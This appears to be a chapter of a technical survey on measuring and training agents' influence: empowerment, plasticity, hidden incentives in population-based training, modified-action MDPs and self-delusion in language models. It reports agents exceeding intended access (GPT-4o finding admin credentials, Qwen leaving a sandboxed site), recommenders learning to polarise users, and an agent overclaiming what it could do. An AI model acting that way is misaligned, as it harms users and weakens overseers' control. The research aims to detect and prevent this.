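The capacity of a noisy channel is the most information it can carry. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) applies this measure to agents, treating an agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor readings as the signal received. It defines empowerment as the capacity of that channel. The paper notes that mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which variable affects which, whereas capacity has a causal direction because it assumes complete freedom to choose the input. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) states the causal requirement in terms of interventions. The calculation needs probabilities such as P(opinion | do(post)), the distribution of opinions when the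 post is set by intervention. Ordinary logs can supply these only if nothing else affects both the action and the outcome.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Klyubin and his colleagues placed a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source and gave it a sensor with 16 possible readings that roughly indicated the source's location. They used an evolutionary search to find the best set of moves for each starting point. Near the source, a set of four moves was enough for the agent to produce any of the 16 readings within four steps, so its empowerment was 4 bits. From 20 cells away, it couldn't reach the far side of the source in time and could produce only seven readings, so its empowerment was log₂ 7, or 2.807 bits.

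Unlike the subtraction, the capacity doesn't show the direction of an action's effect. It would still be 0.215 bits if the two posts swapped effects. It also doesn't depend only on the difference in probabilities. Posts that roused 0 and 50 per cent of users would have a capacity of 0.32 bits, while posts that roused 25 and 75 per cent would have 0.19, although the influence is 0.5 in both cases.

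### Finding the best mix

With two posts, anyone can find the maximum by trying different values of p. For larger problems, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and his co-authors set out as follows:

- Start with any mix that gives every action some probability, such as half and half.
- For each action a, calculate how far its outcomes are from the overall outcomes: d(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) log₂[P(s | do(a)) / P(s)], where the sum runs over the outcomes s.
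- Multiply the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
- Repeat until the average of the distances stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

For the recommender, the first round gives distances of 0.186 bits for the polarising post and 0.242 bits for the neutral one, which average to the earlier figure of 0.214 bits. The neutral post has more distinctive outcomes because it leaves nearly everyone calm, so the algorithm lowers the polarising post's share to 49 per cent. Later rounds bring this share down towards 46.5 per cent, where both distances equal 0.215 bits and the shares stop changing. The true capacity always lies between the average distance and the largest one, so the gap between them shows how close the algorithm is to it.

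### Choices that change the answer

An analyst has to decide how far ahead to look. Suppose that roused users stay roused, and that each further post has the same chance as before of rousing someone who is still calm. The capacity from the whole series of posts to the user's final opinion is then:

| Number of posts | Roused if all are polarising | Roused if all are neutral | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
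| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.215 |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 97% | 34% | 0.38 |
| 30 | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

Across thirty posts, the recommender seems to have almost no influence, because nearly everyone ends up roused whatever it shows. It can still control how soon that happens, but a measure based only on the final opinion doesn't capture this. Klyubin et al. mention that one could use the whole series of readings instead of the last one.

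Empowerment also depends on whether the agent fixes its actions in advance or can respond to what it sees. For example, a provocative post might reverse whatever opinion a user holds, with users equally likely to start out roused or calm. If a recommender commits to two posts in advance, both final opinions are equally likely whichever posts it picks, so its empowerment over that opinion is zero. If it can check the user's opinion after the first post, it can choose a second post that produces either opinion, so its empowerment is one bit. Most calculations assume fixed sequences because this makes them much simpler. Salge and colleagues expected this assumption to make little difference in most settings, but they also report that average empowerment across situations never falls when an agent can distinguish more of them.

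Klyubin and his co-authors count only the effects that the agent can perceive. They give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. Most recommenders observe clicks but not opinions. The polarising post gets clicks from 60 per cent of users and the neutral one from 40 per cent, so the capacity from post to click is only 0.03 bits. Someone worried about polarisation would want to measure the capacity from post to opinion, which is 0.215 bits, but the original definition leaves this out unless the recommender can observe opinions.

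Finally, the analyst can take the maximum mutual information over all policies or calculate it under the policy the agent actually follows. The informed recommender always shows the polarising post, so under its actual policy the mutual information between post and opinion is zero, even if its posts affect opinion.

### One object in one situation

A robot arm can push a block only when the block is within reach. Averaging the arm's influence over all situations would hide this, so *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) measures an agent's influence on one object in one situation. This **causal action influence** is the mutual information between the agent's action and the object's next state, given the current situation, when the agent picks its actions uniformly at random. For the recommender and a user's opinion,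 it is the 0.214 bits from showing each post half the time. It can't exceed one-step empowerment over the same object, which is the maximum over all action distributions, and it is easier to compute.

Random actions are enough to detect influence. Seitzer et al. prove that if an object's next state depends on the action under any one policy, it also does under every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. The measure is therefore the same for a given situation whichever action the agent chooses. A robot arm next to a block still counts as having influence over it when the arm moves away, because a different movement would have pushed the block.

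In the experiments, a neural network learned to predict the block's next position from the current situation and an action. The program then drew 64 random actions and scored the situation by how much the predictions for them differed from their average. A low score counted as a sign that the arm had no influence at that moment. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the score was higher 97 per cent of the time for a situation in which the arm could affect the object than for one in which it couldn't. The figure was 79 per cent for a signal of whether the arm was touching the object, and an earlier method that used a network's attention weights did no better than guessing. The reference answers for this task came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step, so they weren't perfect.

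Seitzer and colleagues then used the measure to help robots learn. A simulated robot rewarded only for its influence over an object learned to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air after 2,000 attempts. When they added the influence reward to the ordinary task reward, the robot reached a 60 per cent success rate four times faster. Exploring with the actions that the network predicted would have the largest effect roughly doubled the speed of learning.

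All of this relies on the network's predictions. Seitzer and colleagues found that deep networks sometimes had difficulty learning the causal link between actions and objects, and they warn against using a network to evaluate actions absent from its training data.

### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Empowerment is harder to measure in language model agents because their actions and observations are text. Counting how often each action leads to each result hardly works when one web page can appear in thousands of slightly different forms. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method that avoids this problem and hoped to use it to assess an agent's general ability without writing tasks for it.

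*Effective empowerment* uses the agent's actual policy instead of the maximum over policies. It is the mutual information between the agent's action and a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The delay between the action and the later state is random, with shorter delays more likely.

Their estimator is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling real examples from false ones. A network sees the current text and has to pick out what really came later from a batch that also contains pieces of other runs. To do this well, it has to learn how much more likely a given future is after this text than in general. The researchers train one score that uses only the current text and another that also uses the agent's action. The estimate is the average of

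score(text, action, future) − score(text, future).

The general likelihood of the future cancels out, which leaves the amount that knowing the action adds. But each score also contains a leftover term that vanishes only with perfect training and unlimited false examples, so the estimates can be biased, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the estimates are negative, although true mutual information cannot be.

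The method was tested on two games small enough for direct counting. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in the way. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as direct counting, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When another model reworded the descriptions of each state, direct counting became much less accurate, but the estimator did not.

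Empowerment also rose and fell with performance in these games. Without the instruction to reason before acting, the agents did worse, and their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

The results on realistic tasks were more mixed. The researchers tested four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. On three of the four kinds of site, empowerment rose with reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part of those tasks was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. Across all sites and models, the correlation was only 0.39, although the best of the simpler measures, such as how varied the visited pages were, reached only 0.16.

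They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On airline tasks, the larger models had more empowerment and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment. They issued many different invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. The commands did determine the messages, but this influence was not useful.

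Another odd result concerns Qwen, which had fairly high empowerment on the copy of Reddit despite failing most of its tasks there. In about 40 per cent of its runs, it left the copy for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues attribute this to Qwen confusing the copy with the original. The empowerment estimate reflected the range of pages that Qwen's actions led to, but not which site Qwen believed it was on.

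Effective empowerment can also credit one action with the effects of others if something else affects both the action and the outcome. Imagine a recommender that receives an instruction each week, either to rouse its users or to calm them, and puts a red border around its posts in the weeks it has to rouse them. The border has no effect on anyone, but it predicts users' later opinions, so the two share information. Song and colleagues' agents also pursued goals that varied from run to run. An action that reveals an agent's goal helps to predict where its later actions will take it, even if the action itself achieves nothing. Direct counting from the same runs has this problem too, so the close agreement between the two methods doesn't rule it out.

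### Running the calculation on the agent's own model

Apart from this complication, the measures so far are about actual influence, since they depend on the effects of actions in the world or on an outsider's estimate of those effects. But the formula can also use the probabilities an agent itself assigns to the results of its actions, if those are known.

The mistaken recommender believes that a user is roused with probability 0.1 after either post. If that were true, learning which post the user saw would reveal nothing about the user's opinion, so the capacity is 0 bits under the recommender's model, compared with 0.215 bits under the true probabilities. Salge and colleagues note more generally that an agent calculating its own empowerment gets only an approximation, and that errors in its world model can skew the result.

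A gap between the two results shows that something is wrong with the agent's model, but the absence of a gap doesn't show that the model is right. Judging from the definitions, a positive gap would mean that the agent underestimates its influence, and a negative one that it overestimates it, as Claudius did when it promised to deliver goods in person. But suppose a recommender has the two posts the wrong way round, and thinks that the neutral post rouses 60 per cent of users and the polarising one 10 per cent. Its own model gives the correct value of 0.215 bits, even though it is wrong about the effect of each post. Its believed influence is −0.5 and its actual influence is 0.5. It would be safer to compare the believed and true probabilities for each action, and to use bits only as a summary.

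Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, draw the same distinction. They call empowerment objective when it is calculated from the true probabilities and subjective when it is calculated from the agent's beliefs. They work with active inference, a theory from neurobiology in which an agent acts on explicit beliefs about the world and explicit preferences about what it will observe. Because the beliefs are explicit, subjective empowerment is easy to calculate. But in their example, a simulated agent in a small T-shaped maze, the two figures are equal by design.

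The robot experiments come closer, although Seitzer and colleagues had a different purpose. Their network's predictions are a kind of subjective model, and the 97 per cent figure shows how well the influence in that model matched the arm's actual influence. It covers only whether the arm had influence, not how much or in which direction. It's also debatable whether the predictions were the robot's beliefs, because the robot's policy didn't plan with the network, which mainly supplied rewards and suggested actions to explore.

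Nobody appears to have measured the gap for a language model. Song and colleagues did compare effective empowerment with the theoretical maximum, and found that agents fell further short of it as they added boxes to Gridworld or disks to the Tower of Hanoi. But an agent can fall short because it doesn't realise what its actions could do, because it plans badly, or because its goal doesn't call for much variety. Isolating the first cause would require the model's own probabilities. Richens and colleagues used either-or goals to recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices, and the same method might work here, at least in a small environment.

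### How much the world influences the agent

An agent's observations also influence its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) calls this influence **plasticity** and measures both it and empowerment with directed information. Directed information adds up, step by step, how much one sequence helps predict the next item in another, beyond what the second sequence's own past already predicts. Unlike mutual information, it measures the flow of information from actions to observations separately from the flow in the opposite direction.

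An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. If Alice and Bob play poker, each player's moves are the other's observations, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. The recommender in the main example observes nothing before it chooses, so it has no plasticity. While that is true, evidence about roused users cannot change what it shows.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximize both plasticity and empowerment at once. Over any given interval, their sum has an upper limit that depends on the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light is on or off at random, so the mouse has plenty to learn from the light but no control over it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse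 learns nothing new from it.

Their main definition of plasticity uses only the agent's actions, so an agent that learned a great deal about its own influence but went on acting as before would have zero plasticity. They suggest replacing the actions with the agent's internal state, which would be more useful for tracking how its beliefs change.

### Influence that serves no goal

Empowerment takes no account of what anyone wants, so a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to achieve their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it, and a robot decides which controls will work. The robot can switch on a board of seven toggles unrelated to the goals. At each step the person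 can flip one toggle or leave the board alone, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can switch on the controls that lead to the goals. There are then only 13 possible histories, because the person reaches one of four goals at one of three steps or reaches none, and empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the toggles and leave all four goals out of reach.

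They prove that the relationship does hold in one direction. If a person could reliably reach whichever goal they had, an observer could work out the goal from what happened. The person's actions must then carry at least enough information into the world to identify the goal, and empowerment can't be lower than that amount. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee that the person can reach their goals, and neither does an observer's ability to work out the goal. If someone rewired the controls so that pursuing each goal always produced the result meant for another, an observer who knew about the rewiring could identify the goal as easily as before, but the person would never reach it.

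These examples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had rewired anything. Empowerment and how much outcomes revealed about goals tended to rise together, but when the situations were compared in groups of 50, the same situation ranked best on both measures in only 58 per cent of groups.

High empowerment therefore doesn't show that an agent seeks influence. The 0.215 bits from post to opinion depend only on the posts and the users, so they would be the same for a recommender that maximises clicks, one that avoids polarising people and one that picks posts at random. An instrumental control incentive captures whether the recommender's goal gives it a reason to use its influence. Some agents do seek influence for its own sake, such as the robot built by Seitzer and colleagues, which does so because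 it is rewarded for having influence.

A sudden rise in empowerment may still be worth an overseer's attention. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, and the difference was clearest for passwords. The researchers suggest using such jumps to spot agents gaining more access than anyone intended, without listing the dangerous actions in advance. In this experiment, though, GPT-4o had to log in to do its assigned task. An agent seeking administrator access for its own sake would produce the same jump. An overseer could start to tell the two cases apart by setting a task that doesn't require a login and seeing whether the agent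 logs in anyway.

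## Which of their own effects learning algorithms learn to exploit

Two recommenders with the same posts, users and goal can learn to exploit different effects of their actions if their developers trained them differently. Like the recommender that learned to polarise by trial and error, neither needs a model of its effects. The difference arises because a training method can credit an action with some of its consequences and leave out the rest.

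Suppose a post is so irritating that nobody clicks on it, but it leaves users stirred up and more likely to click on other things for the rest of the week. A recommender will learn to avoid this post if training credits each post only with its own clicks. But if training runs many recommenders for a week and copies those with the most clicks, it may favor recommenders that show the post, even though nobody programmed the system to account for lasting moods.

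### Present, revealed and pursued

**Auto-induced distributional shift** is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, along with tests of whether a learning algorithm will exploit such changes. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Some of these shifts are welcome, such as when drivers heed a system's warning and avoid the collision it predicted.

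They use three words for how far an incentive has got:

- An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

The irritating post raises the week's clicks, so the incentive to show it exists under both training methods. Crediting each post with its own clicks hides that incentive from the recommender, while copying the week's best recommenders can reveal it. A recommender might still not pursue a revealed incentive, because its network is too small, its training is too short or it is unlucky. So when a complicated system doesn't exploit an effect, it's hard to know whether the incentive was hidden or the system failed to learn. Krueger and colleagues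 therefore made their tests so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

One test is a prediction task with no inputs. In each round the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers vary at random around 0, so the best predictions for the current round are 0 and 0. However, a prediction above 0.5 for y₂ removes all the randomness from y₁ in the next round:

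y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²), y₂ ~ N(0, 1), where s = 0 if the last prediction of y₂ was above 0.5, and s = 1 otherwise.

Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both y₁ and y₂ has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. If it instead predicts slightly over 0.5 for y₂, its expected error on y₂ rises to about 1.25, but its error on y₁ falls to 0, so the worse prediction of y₂ lowers its total error. The designers want honest predictions, so a learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂.

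The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating costs ½ now and brings in 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The designers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect, and cooperating counts as a failure. (It seems odd to want an agent to defect, but an agent that cares only about the present has no reason to change its future inputs.)

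Ordinary learners, which update slightly after each round, almost never failed either test. Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners into population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, although the losses and rewards were the same as before.

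The agent in the prisoner's dilemma consists of a single adjustable number, its probability of defecting. It cannot store a belief about the next round, but an observer who explained its cooperation as a choice would infer that the agent treats its actions as having a large influence on later rewards.

### How a short-sighted learner ends up acting for the future

Part of the explanation is that population-based training works on a longer time scale than the learners inside it. If it compares them only every ten rounds, those that cooperated have higher rewards by the time it makes copies. Krueger and colleagues checked this by replacing the copying step with a different outer process that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was more than 1.

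But population-based training also produced cooperation when it compared learners after every round, which a longer time scale can't explain. The researchers hypothesize that it picks up a correlation with past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

They trace this through a population of five cooperators, who each get 0. One switches to defecting and gets ½, so the algorithm replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy gets ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector gets −½. Once both have defected, they get −½ a round and the three remaining cooperators still get 0, so the algorithm starts replacing the defectors with cooperators.

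Q-learning can fail through the same correlation, even without a population. In the version they tested, the agent keeps an average of the immediate reward that has followed each action, usually takes the action with the higher average, and acts at random a tenth of the time. If its previous action had nothing to do with its current one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so it would defect. In practice, the agent tends to repeat its previous action. When defecting has the higher average, the agent switches to it, gets ½ once and then −½ in every further round, until the average for defecting falls below that for cooperating and it switches back. The averages therefore credit each action with the effects of the action that usually precedes it, much as evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence.

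In three of five runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Those five belonged to a larger set in which 10 of 30 runs failed, and some failures lasted for 50,000 rounds. To get this result, the researchers had to give the agent a false memory of having received −½ for defecting and start it as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The result shows that Q-learning can exploit an effect it has no instruction to take into account, but gives little evidence of how often that would happen without such a setup.

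### Swapping environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed **context swapping**. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and all move to another copy after every round. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's performance relative to the others. This reduced failures in both tests to about the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Q-learning with context swapping passed in every run.

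Swapping failed in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of these changes. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning worse.

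Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies become different over time. One copy might end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly people who read about politics, so a recommender that moves between them needs to behave differently in each. The two unit tests avoid this problem because their copies never differ by more than one recent action.

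The simulation is weaker evidence than the tests. The researchers built the shifts into it, describe it as extremely crude, and got consistent results only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests. A recommender that learns faster might also change its users faster, whatever its incentives. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change in users only above 60 per cent accuracy, and with less change at low accuracy.

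### When the motor does something else

Population-based training changed which later rewards counted. A training objective can also contain a hidden assumption about the first step, from the agent's choice to what its body does.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor, for a reward of 6, or along a ledge. On the ledge it can drive fast for a reward of 10, slowly for 8, or backwards for 0. When the program commands "fast" on the ledge, a fault makes the motor run backwards half the time. All other commands work correctly.

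In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) model such cases as a **modified-action Markov decision process**. This is an ordinary decision problem, with states, actions and rewards, plus P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. They compare several training objectives that all lead to the best policy when the agent executes exactly what its policy selects.

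*Reward maximisation* looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

max over π of E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π],

where γ is a discount on later rewards, taken as 1 for the robot. This compares whole policies by the rewards they really bring in, so whatever the motor does is already in the figures. Commanding "fast" on the ledge brings in 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average, and "slow" brings in 8. The robot takes the ledge and drives slowly.

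*Bellman optimality*, the basis of Q-learning, gives each action a value Q built from its immediate reward and the value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

P_A doesn't appear in this equation. The algorithm credits each reward to the action that the robot executed, so when the motor runs backwards, the reward of 0 is credited to "backwards" and "fast" keeps its value of 10. The ledge's value is then calculated as if the robot will always execute the best action there, which gives 10. The robot therefore goes to the ledge and commands "fast", but its actual average reward is 5.

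The remaining two objectives replace the best next action with the one that the current policy leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

With a faulty motor, a′ could be either the action the robot commands next or the action it actually takes. The *virtual policy value* uses the command, drawing a′ from the policy itself, π(s′). Once the robot's policy is to drive fast, this also gives the ledge a value of 10. The *empirical policy value* uses the action actually taken, drawing a′ from P_A. It gives the ledge a value of 5, so the robot takes the corridor. However, this objective accounts for faults only in later steps, not in the current one. If the robot found itself on the ledge, it would still command "fast", because it picks the action with the highest Q, and the Q for "fast" is calculated as if the motor will carry out the command.

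| Objective | Algorithm | Value given to the ledge | Route | Command on the ledge | Real average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | 8 | Ledge | Slow | 8 |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | 10 | Ledge | Fast | 5 |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Ledge | Fast | 5 |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | 5 | Corridor | Fast | 6 |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if the agent's actions were not altered, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none.

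Their experiments included a small grid on which an agent could drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky brought a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves were random and tended to take it away from the goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to go around it. Other researchers had suggested that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does and Q-learning doesn't. Virtual Sarsa is evidence against this, because it learns about its current policy and still drinks the whisky.

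Langlois and Everitt conclude that each objective optimises its own causal influence diagram, which may not be the true one. In the diagram for Bellman optimality, the policy directly determines the action, with no arrow from the fault to the action. The update rule determines the subjective model of a system like this robot, and more experience won't correct it.

The result also depends on which action the engineers log. If they recorded the command instead of the executed action, Q-learning would count the fault as part of the environment's response to "fast". It would then value "fast" at 5, and the robot would drive slowly. An analyst who knows the robot's goal and the algorithm's name could still make the wrong prediction without knowing which action is logged.

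### Taking one's own output as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Developers can turn one into an agent by training it on records of an expert and having it take the action it predicts the expert would take next. This creates a problem because the model's own actions, unlike the expert's, aren't evidence of what the expert knew.

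Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who always knew where the prize was, so in the records, whichever box the expert opened contained the prize. The model doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain of success:

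P(prize | opens box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = ½.

The same happens if it picks box 2. If we read its predictions as beliefs about its own influence, they imply that opening a box puts the prize inside. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It happens because a hidden variable, the location of the prize, affected both the expert's choices and the results.

The delusion can survive contrary evidence. In another of their examples, a model imitates an expert who plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Before the pull, it gave each arm a one in five chance of being the best.

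- If it treats the pull as an intervention, only the missing payout counts. The weight for arm 3 is 0.25 and for each other arm 0.75, so the chance that arm 3 is the best falls to 0.25/3.25, or 8 per cent.
- If it treats the pull as something the expert did, the weights become 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for arm 3 and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each other arm. The chance that arm 3 is the best rises to 0.15/0.45, or 33 per cent.

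After three failures in a row on arm 3, the deluded model's estimate of the chance would be 67 per cent. Ortega and colleagues published three twenty-round runs of each kind. In one deluded run, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five payouts, and in another it mostly pulled a different bad arm. In all three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

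The delusion doesn't arise if the model can see everything the expert's choices depended on, and it does little harm if the model's observations reveal most of it. Otherwise, more recordings of the expert won't help. Ortega and colleagues propose having the model choose its own actions during training, while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each step. The model's training score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, but the model then continues from the action it chose itself.

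Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that no expert is necessary if the model can train on the results of its own actions. In their language model example, the model has to guess who wrote a research paper and writes "Maxwell". The name is now in its context, where it looks as if it was written by someone who knew who the author was, so the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

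They also describe an error that leads an agent to underestimate its influence. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from the games of players who chose at random. They won a quarter of the games they began with a diamond and half of those they began with a heart. When asked for the first move of a winning game, the model therefore picks a heart with probability 2/3. After a first diamond, it would have picked two more and won, but it predicts its later moves as though a random player were going to make them.

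Retraining the model on its own games gradually fixes this. The data now include the model's later moves, so a diamond start always wins, and the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes both kinds of error in the limit, and they found that small models trained on simple games improved as predicted. They suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning makes language models more capable.

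### What language models do with their own output

Later experiments on language models fit parts of this account. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of choices among ten buttons in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 per cent of the time. The small model behaves like the deluded slot-machine player, but it may just be copying, without inferring what an expert knew.

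The larger model instead settled too early on the best button it had tried. Pressing a new button reveals its reward, and the model made too little use of that effect. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts increased exploration, though exploration remained below the ideal. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that both imitation and reinforcement learning improved results on similar tasks but produced short-sighted policies, which it attributes to training data with few exploratory choices. So reinforcement learning doesn't by itself determine whether a model will act to gain information.

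A model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, looking up a number in a list at each turn and adding it. They replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. They marked a new answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, so earlier errors didn't count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. This resembles the card game, because a record of wrong sums is evidence that whoever wrote it can't add, and a good predictor would therefore continue it with more wrong sums.

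Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Douglas and colleagues would expect this, but Sinha and colleagues offer a second explanation. These models' earlier reasoning is deleted between turns, so they may work out each turn afresh. Removing the history helped ordinary models too. The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter, raising it by one at each step, where they had failed to keep the running total.

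Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested most directly whether a model treats its own answer as evidence, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it answer again with its first answer either visible or hidden. In most conditions it also received advice, supposedly from another model. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With no advice and the first answer visible, it never changed its answer and became overconfident by about 21 percentage points. Seeing its own answer must have raised its confidence, because it had received no new information about the city.

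When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared. The model changed its answer 33.2 per cent of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. A careful reasoner would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own earlier one, because only the other model's answer adds some evidence about the city. Simple copying doesn't explain the result either, because when the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model usually corrected it.

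A model can treat its own words as actions only if it can tell them from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that chat models can make this distinction. They had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same questions, and measured how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. A version of one of these models from before any chat training showed no such difference. Among chat models, the effect was missing at around 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion.

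In a model whose developers published each stage of its training, the effect first appeared after training on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. On Ortega and colleagues' account, training on fixed examples shouldn't be enough to teach a model to treat its own output as an intervention. But a model could recognise its earlier answer and trust it more for that reason, as Gemma 3 seems to do, without treating it as an intervention.

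## Designing agents that leave a variable out of their plans

The training methods in the previous section sometimes hid an effect from a learner by accident, because of how they assigned credit, but designers can also do this on purpose. If the informed recommender rouses users only because its calculation includes the effect of their opinions on clicks, then removing that effect should remove the incentive. Researchers have proposed doing this in an agent's training objective and in its reasoning when it makes a decision.

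### Training as though opinions followed a forecast

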